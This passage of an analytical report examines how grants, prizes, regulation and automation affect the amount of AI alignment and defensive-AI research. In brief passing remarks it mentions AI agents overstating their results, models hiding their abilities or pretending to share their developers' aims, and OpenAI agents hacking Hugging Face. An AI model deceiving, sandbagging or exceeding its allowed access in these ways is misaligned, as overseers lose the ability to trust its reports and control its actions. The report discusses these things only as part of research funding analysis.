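where g describes how quickly failures decline as safety work increases. The elasticity of safety work to the cost of failures is therefore 1/(1 + g), which is 0.5 if g is 1 and 0.67 if g is 0.5. Doubling the cost of failures would raise safety work by 41 or 59 percent, and a subsidy that halved the firms' cost of safety work would have the same effect. These responses are larger than those for energy prices and compliance costs, but they come from an assumed formula. Doubling fines would also have less effect than doubling the whole cost of failures, which includes damage to a firm's reputation.

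Audits of the provider can shift safety work from the firms to the provider without increasing the total. Suppose the firms want 100 units of safety work in total, and the provider's training is worth 40 of them, so the firms add 60. If an audit forces the provider to supply 70, the firms cut their own contribution to 30 and the total stays at 100. An audit raises the total only if it requires more than 100 units from the provider. The number of safety staff at the provider would rise whether or not the total did, so a regulator who looked only at the provider could easily think the rule had worked when it hadn't.

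Fines and strict audits reduce profits, which could slow the adoption of AI, while subsidies need public money. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, so the model is more relevant to chatbots that give bad legal advice than to systems that might deceive their auditors.

### When a weak rule reduces safety

A minimum standard can lower safety if a regulator sets it too low and applies it to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general AI system and a specialist company that adapts it for a field such as medicine. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two companies share, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

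Suppose the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally, and set the revenue and cost parameters to 1, as Laufer and colleagues do in their example. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.50. If the regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly less than it already has, the developer can stop investing in safety because the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist's profit falls from about 0.19 to 0.005, but that is still better than leaving the market, so it adds all 0.49 itself and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

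The drop in this example, which assumes an equal split, is tiny. But Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, some weak standard reduces safety under any split that gives both companies some revenue. A standard at or above the unregulated level can't reduce safety.

Rules on both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles from 0.50 to 1. With the same equal split, both companies' profits also rise, from about 0.19 to 0.25. Each company wants the other to invest more, but without a law neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so. This may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

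Regulation doesn't backfire in this way in Tsoy's model. He attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' model treating costs more simply and leaving out the kind of competition and bargaining over fees that his includes. A regulator can't tell from theory alone which model is closer to the AI industry. None of the formal models here uses a measured elasticity for AI, so they can help a government avoid a badly designed rule but can't predict how much research a good one would produce.

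### A range for prices and rules

The measured elasticities come from energy and pollution control:

| Cause | Measure of research | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Energy price, first year (Popp) | Share of patents | 0.06 |
| Energy price, fifth year | Share of patents | 0.22 |
| Energy price, long run | Share of patents | 0.35 |
| Compliance costs (Jaffe and Palmer) | Research spending | 0.15 |
| Compliance costs (Jaffe and Palmer) | Patents | No clear relationship |

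A reasonable planning range for the elasticity of research with respect to a price or compliance cost is 0.1 to 0.35, with 0.2 as a middle value, once the change has lasted about five years or more. At these values, doubling the price or cost would raise research by 7 to 27 percent, with 15 percent as the middle value. For the first two years, 0.05 to 0.1 is more realistic. The range doesn't apply to bans, and it may be too low where a price also reduces competing research, as fuel prices did for cars.

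The upper half of this range is based on energy prices, which have no real counterpart in AI. Drivers and factories pay for energy every day, so an invention that saves fuel earns money straight away. Computing power is also a large running cost, but alignment methods don't usually reduce it, and a higher price for computing would mainly reward research on efficiency. That could speed up capability research, because a developer with more efficient methods can do more with the same computers.

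Compliance costs are a closer match, since AI developers can pay for audits and safety tests much as factories pay for pollution control. But Jaffe and Palmer studied industries that already spent money on compliance. If a new law raised a developer's compliance costs from $1 million to $10 million, an elasticity of 0.15 would imply 41 percent more research, though nobody has tested that elasticity on a tenfold increase. The effect would also depend on what the law required, because a developer could spend all of the extra $9 million on paperwork.

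## What have alignment and defensive AI programmes shown so far?

Alignment and defensive AI programmes can't yet be used to confirm or correct the elasticities from medicine, energy and defence, because none has measured how much of the research would have happened anyway. Funders have quickly found many willing researchers, and a government contest has produced tools that find and repair software flaws cheaply. The closest to a controlled test is a study of national AI policies, which covers AI as a whole rather than safety. It found that AI inventors' patenting at first grew more slowly in countries that had adopted such policies than in countries that hadn't.

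### Coefficient Giving's call for proposals

In early 2025 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for technical safety research. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas, with typical grants of $50,000 to $5 million. The foundation expected to spend about $40 million over five months, or substantially more if the applications were good enough. It described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding.

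Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the foundation's technical safety giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The 2025 total covered more than 200 grants, so the average grant was less than $0.8 million. The larger totals given earlier also include security and fieldbuilding.

The call helped produce this increase, but two other changes at about the same time could each have raised giving without it. More capable AI models had made safety experiments more practical, and the foundation had changed its approval process to make grants faster. The call's share of the extra $111 million is therefore unknown.

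The increase is also in money, not necessarily in research. Coefficient Giving now encourages its strongest grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets and higher salaries. More computing may help each researcher do more, but higher salaries may add little research.

Staff time seems to have limited the foundation more than money has. In the letter, its chief executive writes that many of its best grants went to projects that its staff had first helped to create, often by recruiting a founder. These projects were far better than the foundation's minimum standard. If this is typical, doubling the grant budget without hiring more grantmakers would increase research less than doubling both would. The elasticities for medical grants come from an agency that already had committees and thousands of applicants, so they may be too high for a funder that has to help create the projects it funds.

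Even the baseline, meaning what the foundation would spend without a new intervention, is hard to predict. The March 2026 letter warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but a few months later the foundation expected its commitments to roughly triple. A researcher who based the baseline on the letter would have set it far too low, and might have credited the intervention with the difference.

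### The Alignment Project

The British government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and foundations. New partners later raised the total to £27 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. About 7 percent of applicants won a grant, and the average grant was £450,000.

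Some of the winners come from outside the usual alignment field. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and two researchers at Stanford are trying to make the results of AI training more predictable. These grants seem more likely than grants to established safety groups to have drawn researchers away from other work, but a list of awards doesn't show who switched or what they stopped doing. A professor can add an alignment project without dropping anything else, or give it to a student who would have worked on alignment anyway.

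The funding that arrived late gives a rough idea of what extra money can do when good proposals are already waiting. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says its contribution of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) funded more projects that reviewers had already approved, without changing how the institute chose them. At the average grant size, the original £15 million would have funded about 33 projects, OpenAI's money about 12 more, and the other new money about 15 more. The number of projects therefore rises in proportion to the money over this range, an elasticity of 1.

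That can't continue for long, because only 41 shortlisted proposals went unfunded. Funding all 101 on the shortlist at the average grant size would have cost about £45 million. To spend more than that, the institute would have had to return to the 700 or so proposals it had rejected at the first stage, or wait for new ones.

The programme is too young to judge by its results. The UK government announced the awards in February 2026, and its *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. By August, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the institute had closed applications and thought it unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. If promised rounds often fail to open, researchers will reasonably take the next promise less seriously, and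 a lasting programme will get a smaller response than its budget suggests.

### Why a long queue doesn't give an elasticity

An oversubscribed funding call shows that people want the money on the terms offered. Estimating the elasticity of research with respect to funding also requires knowing how good the next projects in line are and what the applicants would do without a grant.

Suppose two fields each have 800 applicants and 60 grants, and the funder doubles the number of grants to 120. In the first field, the next 60 projects are as good as the first 60, and none would happen without a grant. Research rises from 60 units to 120, so the elasticity is 1. In the second field, the next 60 projects are half as useful, and half of them would go ahead with money from elsewhere:

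research before = 60 + (30 × 0.5) = 75

research after = 60 + (60 × 0.5) = 90

elasticity = ln(90/75) / ln 2 ≈ 0.26

The queue is equally long in both fields, but doubling the grants adds four times as much research in the first.

The number of applications also depends on how easy it is to apply. Coefficient Giving asked for only 300 words at first and encouraged people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant. This was sensible for a funder looking for new people, but it made an application weak evidence of commitment. The same team can also apply to several funders. The AI Safety Fund, run by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, chose one group of grantees from more than 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. We can't add these proposals to the Alignment Project's 800 to count applicants without knowing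 how many came from the same people.

Even a field with too many applicants overall can have too few for the work a funder most wants. Coefficient Giving reports in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that it and other funders don't receive promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support, including work to fill important gaps in the security of AI development. A larger budget would do little for those activities until somebody proposed a project.

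The AI Security Institute could learn much more by following the researchers it turned down. The 41 shortlisted applicants who didn't win resemble the 60 winners more than the average researcher does, so comparing the two groups would be a rough version of what Howell did with energy grants. After two years, the institute could check how many in each group were still working on alignment and what they had published. If about half of each group stayed in alignment, the standard error of the difference would be around 10 percentage points, so only an effect of about 20 points or more would stand out clearly. The comparison would also need to account for the reviewers' scores, since the winning proposals were presumably better.

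### Changes of plan at ARIA

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British government funder, has £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally aimed to prove mathematically that an AI system controlling something important, such as a power grid, would stay within stated safety limits. Researchers would write a precise model of the equipment and a precise definition of safety, and a computer would check a proof that the AI's decisions met that definition. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory teams at Oxford, Edinburgh, York and elsewhere, some active and others finished.

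In 2025 ARIA stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme (ARIA, 2025). It moved the £18 million it had reserved for training AI models, about 30 percent of the budget, to the mathematical tools. *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* gives faster-than-expected AI progress as the main reason. ARIA had also come to think that governments were unlikely to agree in time on a common way to control AI systems through such checks, so it put more weight on making society resilient. It later focused the applied part of the programme mainly on cybersecurity (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*).

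The headline budget stayed at £59 million throughout these changes, but the work moved from controlling AI systems towards using them for defence. Counting the whole amount as alignment spending would therefore misrepresent the direction of the research. The change was probably sensible, since general-purpose models may soon do the work of the specialised model that the £18 million would have funded. But it also shows that progress in AI capability can make a safety project unnecessary before it starts, which is unusual in medicine or energy.

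### The Resolution grant

In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The grant is the foundation's largest for AI safety and slightly bigger than all of its technical safety giving in 2025. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is unconditional, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs. Confirmation of the grant came six weeks after the first conversation.

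Resolution wants to use AI models to speed up theoretical alignment research, together with small and medium-sized experiments. It plans to pay staff well above what nonprofits and universities offer, but won't match the shares that leading AI companies give their employees. Part of the unconditional money will go to alignment research at other organisations.

The conditions suggest the foundation isn't sure Resolution can turn all of the money into research. A third of the grant depends on things that money alone can't guarantee. It is therefore too early to count the full $160 million as research funding, and even the $108 million is a commitment to future work. Resolution's staff will grow by more than the field does if it hires from other alignment groups, whereas persuading people to leave capability research will add alignment research and slow capability research a little.

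Nobody can yet tell what this money will achieve. At the Alignment Project's average grant size, $160 million would pay for about 265 university projects. A single well-funded team may achieve more than 265 scattered ones, particularly if the work needs close collaboration and a lot of computing. But funding one team also makes the outcome depend far more on a single organisation.

### Contests and tools for defence

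The clearest results so far come from defensive AI. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the American military's research agency DARPA asked teams to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. At the final in August 2025, DARPA reported that the seven finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in copies of real programs, and repaired 43 of them. The systems also found 18 real flaws and offered 11 repairs. Each task cost about $152 on average.

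DARPA paid $29.5 million in prizes: $7 million to help seven small companies compete, $14 million to the seven teams that reached the final, and $8.5 million to the top three teams in the final. About 70 percent of the money therefore went out before the final, which helped teams afford to compete and makes the contest a mixture of push and pull funding.

The $152 includes the cost of running the tools but excludes the cost of inventing them. Spreading the $29.5 million over 100,000 future tasks would add $295 to each one, while dividing it among the 72 flaws found in the final would add about $410,000 to each flaw. The value of the contest therefore depends mostly on how widely people use the tools. The finalists agreed to publish their systems as open-source software, and four did so immediately, so maintainers of public software can use them without paying for the research again.

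The share of planted flaws that the systems found rose from 37 percent at the 2024 semi-final to more than three-quarters a year later. How much of that progress came from the prizes is unknown, because the AI models that the teams relied on also improved a great deal that year and there was no comparison group using the same models without the prospect of a prize. The contest did produce complete, tested and public systems, which companies had less reason to make on their own.

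Another way to support defence is to give defenders a tool first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. In April 2026 the company limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. This may have given defenders a head start, though the same capability would help attackers if they obtained it. It doesn't test how research responds to funding, because Anthropic had already built the model. A count of repaired flaws would also need to be compared with what the same security teams would have found using other tools.

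Research could make AI models more useful to defenders than to attackers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service. It suggests training a model on defensive skills, such as detecting intrusions, then measuring how much both its defence and its attacks improve. If defence improved by 20 points and attack by 18 (invented figures), the training would have helped attackers almost as much as defenders, although the defence result alone would look impressive. The company adds that an apparent gap between the two may disappear when attackers retrain the model, or when the model stops hiding its abilities.

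Much more public money is coming. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the British government assigned £130 million to two cyber defence programmes, including a £25 million challenge fund for companies, and £120 million to the AI Security Institute. These amounts cover testing, technical standards and day-to-day services as well as research. OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide up to £200 million of resources to a new biosecurity laboratory, largely as computing and credits to use their models. Credits can cost the companies less than their face value to provide, so adding them to cash grants would exaggerate the increase in funding.

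### National AI policies and patents

Governments' efforts to promote AI in general provide much more data. *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, examines AI patents and national policies in 42 countries. The policies include research grants, scholarships, shared computing and, especially in Europe, guidance on trustworthy AI.

They compared the change in each inventor's patenting after a policy with the change among inventors in countries that never had such a policy or did not have one yet. If inventors in the first group went from 1.0 to 1.2 patents a year and those in the second from 1.0 to 1.3, the estimated effect of the policy would be 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 patents a year, even though patenting rose in both groups. Following the same inventors over time keeps a general trend, such as the rise of China, from being mistaken for the effect of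 a policy.

The results followed this pattern. Inventors in countries with a policy increased their AI patenting more slowly than inventors elsewhere, and their patents received fewer citations on average. But the number and share of unusual patents rose, as measured by how little a patent's text resembled other AI patents of the period. Unusual patents took longer to develop and were more likely to receive no citations, but also more likely to become breakthroughs.

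The two versions of the study interpret this differently. In the earlier one, *Innovation Policy and Inventors' Productivity*, Liu and colleagues suggest that inventors turned to riskier projects and that governments often failed to pick the best of them. The later version puts more weight on a recovery in patenting about three years after a policy began, and concludes that the policies succeeded in encouraging exploratory work. The recovery makes the later interpretation more plausible, but many of the largest national strategies date only from 2017 to 2019, so evidence on their long-run effects is still limited.

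More adventurous research can't explain every country's result either. Countries where patenting grew faster after a policy generally produced fewer unusual patents, and vice versa, which is consistent with inventors trading one for the other. But in many European countries both fell. Liu and colleagues think rules and guidance may have made inventors less flexible, but they didn't test this directly. Another possible explanation is that governments adopted policies just as their AI industries were about to slow down. Liu and colleagues consider this unlikely because official documents are mostly about growth and leadership.

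The study can't supply an elasticity for alignment research, because it compares countries with and without a policy rather than measuring the response to each extra dollar, and because patents miss most alignment work. It does give funders a reason not to judge a programme too early. If a grant persuades researchers to try something difficult, they may publish less for the first two or three years, and a funder who counts papers after eighteen months could close a programme that is working. But a fall in output doesn't prove that researchers are attempting harder work, so funders would need to check whether the unusual projects eventually produce anything that others use.

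### Would companies do the work anyway?

AI companies have commercial reasons to do some safety research. Customers don't want a chatbot that gives away private data or an agent that deletes their files. A company will keep paying to prevent such failures until the next improvement costs more than it earns. If a foundation pays outsiders to do the same work, the company may use their results and spend its own money on something else:

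additional research = funded research − research that others would otherwise have done

If a grant pays for 10 researcher-years on stopping users from talking a model out of its safeguards, and companies respond by doing 6 fewer, the grant adds 4 researcher-years. Each added year then costs two and a half times what the grant pays per researcher-year. If half of the Alignment Project's 60 projects would have gone ahead without it (an invented share), the cost per additional project rises from £450,000 to £900,000.

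Another argument is that outside safety work can reduce the pressure on companies to do their own. Companies and governments give safety more attention after a visible accident, such as when OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, over several days. Research that prevents small accidents may therefore delay the response that would prevent large ones. Relying on this is risky because it assumes that early accidents will stay small and that companies will fix the underlying problem rather than the visible symptom. The argument is a better reason to fund work that companies neglect than to withhold work that makes today's systems safer.

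The share of funded research that would not have happened anyway probably varies a great deal between topics. OpenAI argues that large developers are well placed to do research that needs their most advanced models and a lot of computing, while outsiders are often as good or better at theory and at ideas that don't fit a company's plans. OpenAI has an interest in describing its own role favourably, but this division makes sense. Outside money is most likely to add research where a company can't expect to sell the result, or where the result might show that its products are unsafe.

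By that standard, Coefficient Giving's 2025 call had mixed priorities. Its eight favourite topics included finding inputs that make models misbehave, which companies already have reasons to study, and detecting models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, which has a less clear commercial reward. It set a high bar for new approaches to aligning systems far more capable than people, which may be the work companies are least likely to pay for. The foundation chose topics partly because its reviewers knew them well, and a project that no company would fund may also be a bad project. The foundation later put much more money into theory through its grant to Resolution.

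Some funders ask about additionality directly. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* says that its Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project, is for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This rule may put off a few applicants who already have money. But all applicants have a reason to say they need the grant, and most can't know what they would have done without it. Tracking what rejected applicants go on to do would again be more informative.

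Paying for research can be worthwhile even when companies would eventually do it themselves. Suppose a company would develop a way to monitor its AI agents in eighteen months, and an outside team with a grant can do it in six. The grant adds nothing to the total amount of research done by the end of the second year, but it makes the method available a year earlier. That year matters a lot if the company releases much more capable agents during it, and very little otherwise.

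Openness can matter as much as timing. A company may keep its method private, or publish too little for others to copy it. If one of five developers would have invented the method anyway, a public version still helps the other four and lets outsiders look for mistakes in it. The published systems from the AI Cyber Challenge have these advantages over a security company's private tools. Publishing also has a downside when the method makes models more capable or helps attackers learn how a defence works.

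### When safety scores rise with capability

Some measures of safety improve whenever models become more capable, so they can't show what safety funding has added. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Safetywashing*. For many language models, they combined each model's scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. Then they checked how closely these scores matched the models' results on common safety tests.

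Scores on many of the safety tests rose closely with capability. On TruthfulQA, for example, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, a model that knows more makes fewer mistakes, whether or not anyone has worked on its honesty. But more capable models weren't reliably better at matching their confidence to their accuracy, and they did worse on a test of dangerous knowledge because they had more of it.

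A high correlation doesn't make a test useless. A model that understands instructions better really is less likely to do some kinds of harm. But developers will produce that improvement while pursuing capability, so a funder who pays for it adds little. The useful quantity is the improvement beyond what more capable models usually show:

additional safety gain = total gain − gain expected from capability alone

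If a model's score on a safety test rises from 60 to 75, and models with the same increase in capability usually gain 12 points, safety research can account for at most 3 of the 15 points, and the company's own staff may have produced even those 3. The same correction applies to software repair, where part of the improvement between DARPA's semi-final and final came from better general models.

Paper counts have a similar weakness. Researchers may write a safety paper about a new model's behaviour because the more capable model gave them something new to test, not because funding moved them into the field. The rise in safety papers at the main conferences is therefore partly a response to AI progress, and any elasticity estimate that attributes the whole rise to funding would be too high.

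## Can enough researchers be found, and does automated research change the answer?

Research grows more slowly than spending partly because funders compete for people who are hard to find. In alignment, beginners seem plentiful, but experienced researchers, founders and grantmakers are scarce. AI models can now do part of the work, mainly on tasks that a computer can score. This makes it easier to turn money into alignment research, but also into capability research.

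### When money raises pay

Most research spending goes on salaries. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) used survey data to show that when the American government spent more on research, scientists' and engineers' pay rose significantly, especially in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. This happened because the supply of scientists and engineers responds little to pay. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research policy works may be 30 to 50 percent too high.

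A simple calculation shows how this limits the elasticity. Suppose a field spends its whole budget on salaries and pays everyone the same. If a 1 percent rise in pay attracts s percent more researcher-years, then

elasticity of researcher-years to funding = s / (1 + s)

With s = 0.25, doubling the budget raises pay by 74 percent and researcher-years by 15 percent. With s = 1, both rise by 41 percent. With s = 3, pay rises by 19 percent and researcher-years by 68 percent.

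Goolsbee's correction brings the defence estimates for direct funding close to the medical ones. In defence, total research spending had an elasticity of about 0.60 to 0.80, but part of that was higher pay. Dividing by 1.3 to 1.5 to remove the pay effect leaves roughly 0.40 to 0.62 for the research itself. The medical estimates count patents, so they don't need this correction. However, they compare one research area with another, and a windfall for one area is too small to change pay for all biologists. If every alignment funder expanded at once, pay would probably rise more, so research would probably respond less than the medical figures suggest.

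Higher pay also affects employers that get no public money. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a column about Goolsbee's work, gives the example of computer manufacturers that had to pay electrical engineers more because the government was hiring them too. In AI, most of this pressure comes from capability research and falls on alignment groups, because companies outspend safety funders by so much that they largely set the pay those groups have to compete with.

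### The cost of changing topic

Alignment is small enough to grow quickly by recruiting from the rest of AI. One percent of the 84,000 to 103,000 academics working on AI in 2020 would be about 840 to 1,030 people, more than all the technical staff in the 2025 headcount. The cost depends on how much it takes to persuade them to switch.

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measured this in medicine, using cases in which the NIH offered grants for research on particular topics. It found that even a small change of direction took substantial funding. An earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year, which implies usual funding of about $330,000 a year. Myers considered one standard deviation a small difference in practice.

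At that price, drawing 200 researchers into alignment would cost an extra $200 million a year, or 11 to 13 percent of what foundations expected to give to AI safety in 2026. But Myers also found that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants were more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

Getting researchers to switch topics probably takes less money in AI than in medicine. A machine-learning researcher can often start on a safety problem with the same computers and software, while a biologist may need new equipment and years of new training. Most of the recent growth in safety papers at the main conferences came from papers with no known tie to a safety organisation or funder, so it seems that many researchers switched without that money. But some of them may have changed their work only slightly, since testing a chatbot's safeguards is close to ordinary machine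 learning. Drawing researchers into work much further from it, such as developing a theory of how to control systems more capable than people, may cost as much as Myers' figures suggest.

### Pay and mentors

Competition from AI companies makes experienced researchers expensive to hire. The 2023 estimate for one safety researcher at a large developer was $400,000 to $600,000 a year, close to the average Alignment Project grant of about $600,000 for a whole project. That estimate is also old, and company shares have since made many employees far richer.

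Hiring a few people at higher salaries can raise the cost of employing everyone else. Suppose a nonprofit pays 20 researchers $200,000 each and wants to hire five more, who won't join for less than $300,000 (all figures are invented). If it pays only the newcomers the higher salary, its wage bill rises by 37.5 percent for 25 percent more researchers, an elasticity of 0.70. If it has to pay everyone the higher salary, the bill rises by 87.5 percent and the elasticity falls to 0.35.

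The share wealth could eventually help alignment groups as well. Some employees who have sold their shares may accept an alignment job at much lower pay, though nobody knows how many.

Training programmes can increase the supply of researchers, but they need experienced people as mentors. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* uses the project and mentor lists published by four programmes, MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, to study what the field is training people to do. Garg had applied for safety research jobs for months, mostly without success. That is one person's experience, but it fits other applicants' complaints and suggests that the shortage isn't of beginners.

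Mentors' time limits how many researchers extra money for trainees can add. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 mentors each take four trainees a year, and that a quarter of the trainees become alignment researchers who would not otherwise have done so. The programmes then add 100 researchers a year. If each mentor takes eight trainees and gives each of them less attention, the share might fall to 15 percent. Doubling the number of trainees would then add only 20 more researchers a year, an elasticity of 0.26. Mentoring also takes time from the mentors' own research. If it takes a fifth of each mentor's year, they lose 20 researcher-years in total.

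The share is hard to measure, since some trainees would have found alignment work anyway. The benefits also take time, because a good trainee may need several years to become a mentor.

### Is money or people the limit?

Several grantmakers say they are limited more by people than by money. Julian Hazell, who works at Coefficient Giving, estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (JulianHazell, 2026) that 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. If they gave out the $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion expected in 2026, each would handle $25 million to $60 million on average.

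In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a colleague, lukeprog (2026), expected a new recruit to direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He wrote that when a position goes unfilled, that money usually stays unspent for another year. He was advertising the job, so he had a reason to stress the shortage, but Coefficient Giving had also just extended its application deadline because too few people had applied.

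The writer Scott Alexander, who has helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, disagreed. He said he could name five organisations that could each make good use of an extra $10 million. The fund hires temporary evaluators to investigate for a month or two, and he wondered why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same. Lukeprog answered that some organisations want money from other donors, some were waiting for a review, and some could spend more only on work below the foundation's standard. Finding founders for new projects also takes the foundation's staff far longer than judging applications.

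Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, divided an estimated 1,400 safety workers by 50 grantmakers and got 28 workers per grantmaker. He thought this was too few to show a shortage of grantmakers, and that some grantmakers should perhaps do research instead. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that the ratio leaves out people who would join the field if somebody funded them.

The two sides may be talking about different amounts of money. Established groups could probably absorb tens of millions of dollars with little extra review, as Alexander suggests. Billions would require new organisations, and people to start and run them. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the foundation had too few grantmakers but had also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

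The shortage of grantmakers looks easier to fix than the shortage of senior researchers. If each grantmaker handles $30 million to $100 million a year, an extra $0.8 billion a year would require 8 to 27 more grantmakers, and an extra $4.8 billion would require 48 to 160. The smaller increase seems achievable within a year or two. The larger one would at least double the profession by most estimates of its present size, though fewer grantmakers would be needed if the money went to a few large organisations or funders checked each grant less carefully.

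### Buying research with computing power

Money could make up for a shortage of researchers if AI models could do their work. The best evidence that they can comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight AI research tasks, including one kind of work close to safety, training models to withstand hostile prompts. In each attempt, the model being tested planned the experiments, and the same separate AI agent always wrote the code and ran them. They gave 24 human experts the same coding agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and compared each model with the best human attempt at each task.

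The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts' results with less than half the computing time, making it 2.3 times as efficient (95 percent range 1.15 to 4.37). Each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The models' final results improved much more slowly. Their scores relative to the experts, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. The models didn't have to decide which problem was worth studying, and that may be the scarcest skill in alignment.

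METR, an outside evaluator, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4 times.

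METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have reached only 1.2 without AI, so AI made progress about 67 percent faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

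Faster coding alone would not produce such a large gain for long. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, considers what happens if other work is the bottleneck. Suppose coding takes a fraction p of a researcher's time, AI makes it k times faster, and the rest of the work takes as long as before:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If p is one half and AI makes coding ten times faster, research becomes 1.8 times faster. Even free, instant code could only double the speed of research. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and AI also helps with work other than coding.

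### Research without a score

AI agents did much worse when they had to invent something or judge for themselves whether they had answered a question. The research group Epoch AI asked agents to discover a new training method that would match a recent human one they had never seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that the best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents also overstated their success.

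In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for AI models, and separate credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions. The agents had completed all the engineering, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and the graders clearly rejected both.

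The agents proposed directions much like the human authors' own, then dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and when AI reviewers criticised the design, they added caveats instead of changing it. The original authors knew that AI had written the papers, which could have biased them, and two papers are a small sample. But a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions.

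Both runs ended with more than half of the model credit unspent. A larger budget would have bought no more research at that point, so the elasticity of research to money was effectively zero. The agents needed somebody with better judgment to tell them what to spend the credit on.

Agents can choose their own questions too, though not yet very good ones. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an automated system wrote five papers without human research input. AI reviewers rated the papers roughly good enough for a workshop but not for a main conference, and rated their novelty low.

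These results are compatible with those from TasteVal and Anthropic. A model can search quickly when it can use a score to see which experiment worked, but it has trouble when it must decide what would count as an answer. Some agents in the last three studies are models older than Opus 5.5, so the gap may already be smaller.

### Capability or safety first?

Automation may speed up capability research before safety research, but this is disputed. Capability research has clear measures of progress, such as how many problems a model solves or how much it costs to train. AI companies also have much more money and computing power than safety groups, and can use their own models before anyone else. A company that expects safety work to slow its releases has another reason to automate capability research first.

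But many safety problems also have scores. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which parallel AI agents looked for better ways to train a strong model using supervision from a weaker one. This is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents reportedly did better than humans, though the human comparison was limited. Agents can also test safeguards against thousands of attacks, or repair planted flaws in hospital software.

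The speedup from automation may therefore vary more within safety research than between safety and capability research. Defensive AI and tests of safeguards could speed up about as much as capability research. Basic alignment theory and the search for hidden goals would lag, because researchers often can't tell whether a result is right. Exaggerated results are also more dangerous in these areas. If an agent wrongly reports a faster training method, a developer can find out by using it, but if an agent wrongly reports that a model has no hidden goals, the developer may release the model. People would have to check such results, and progress would then be limited by how many people can check them well.

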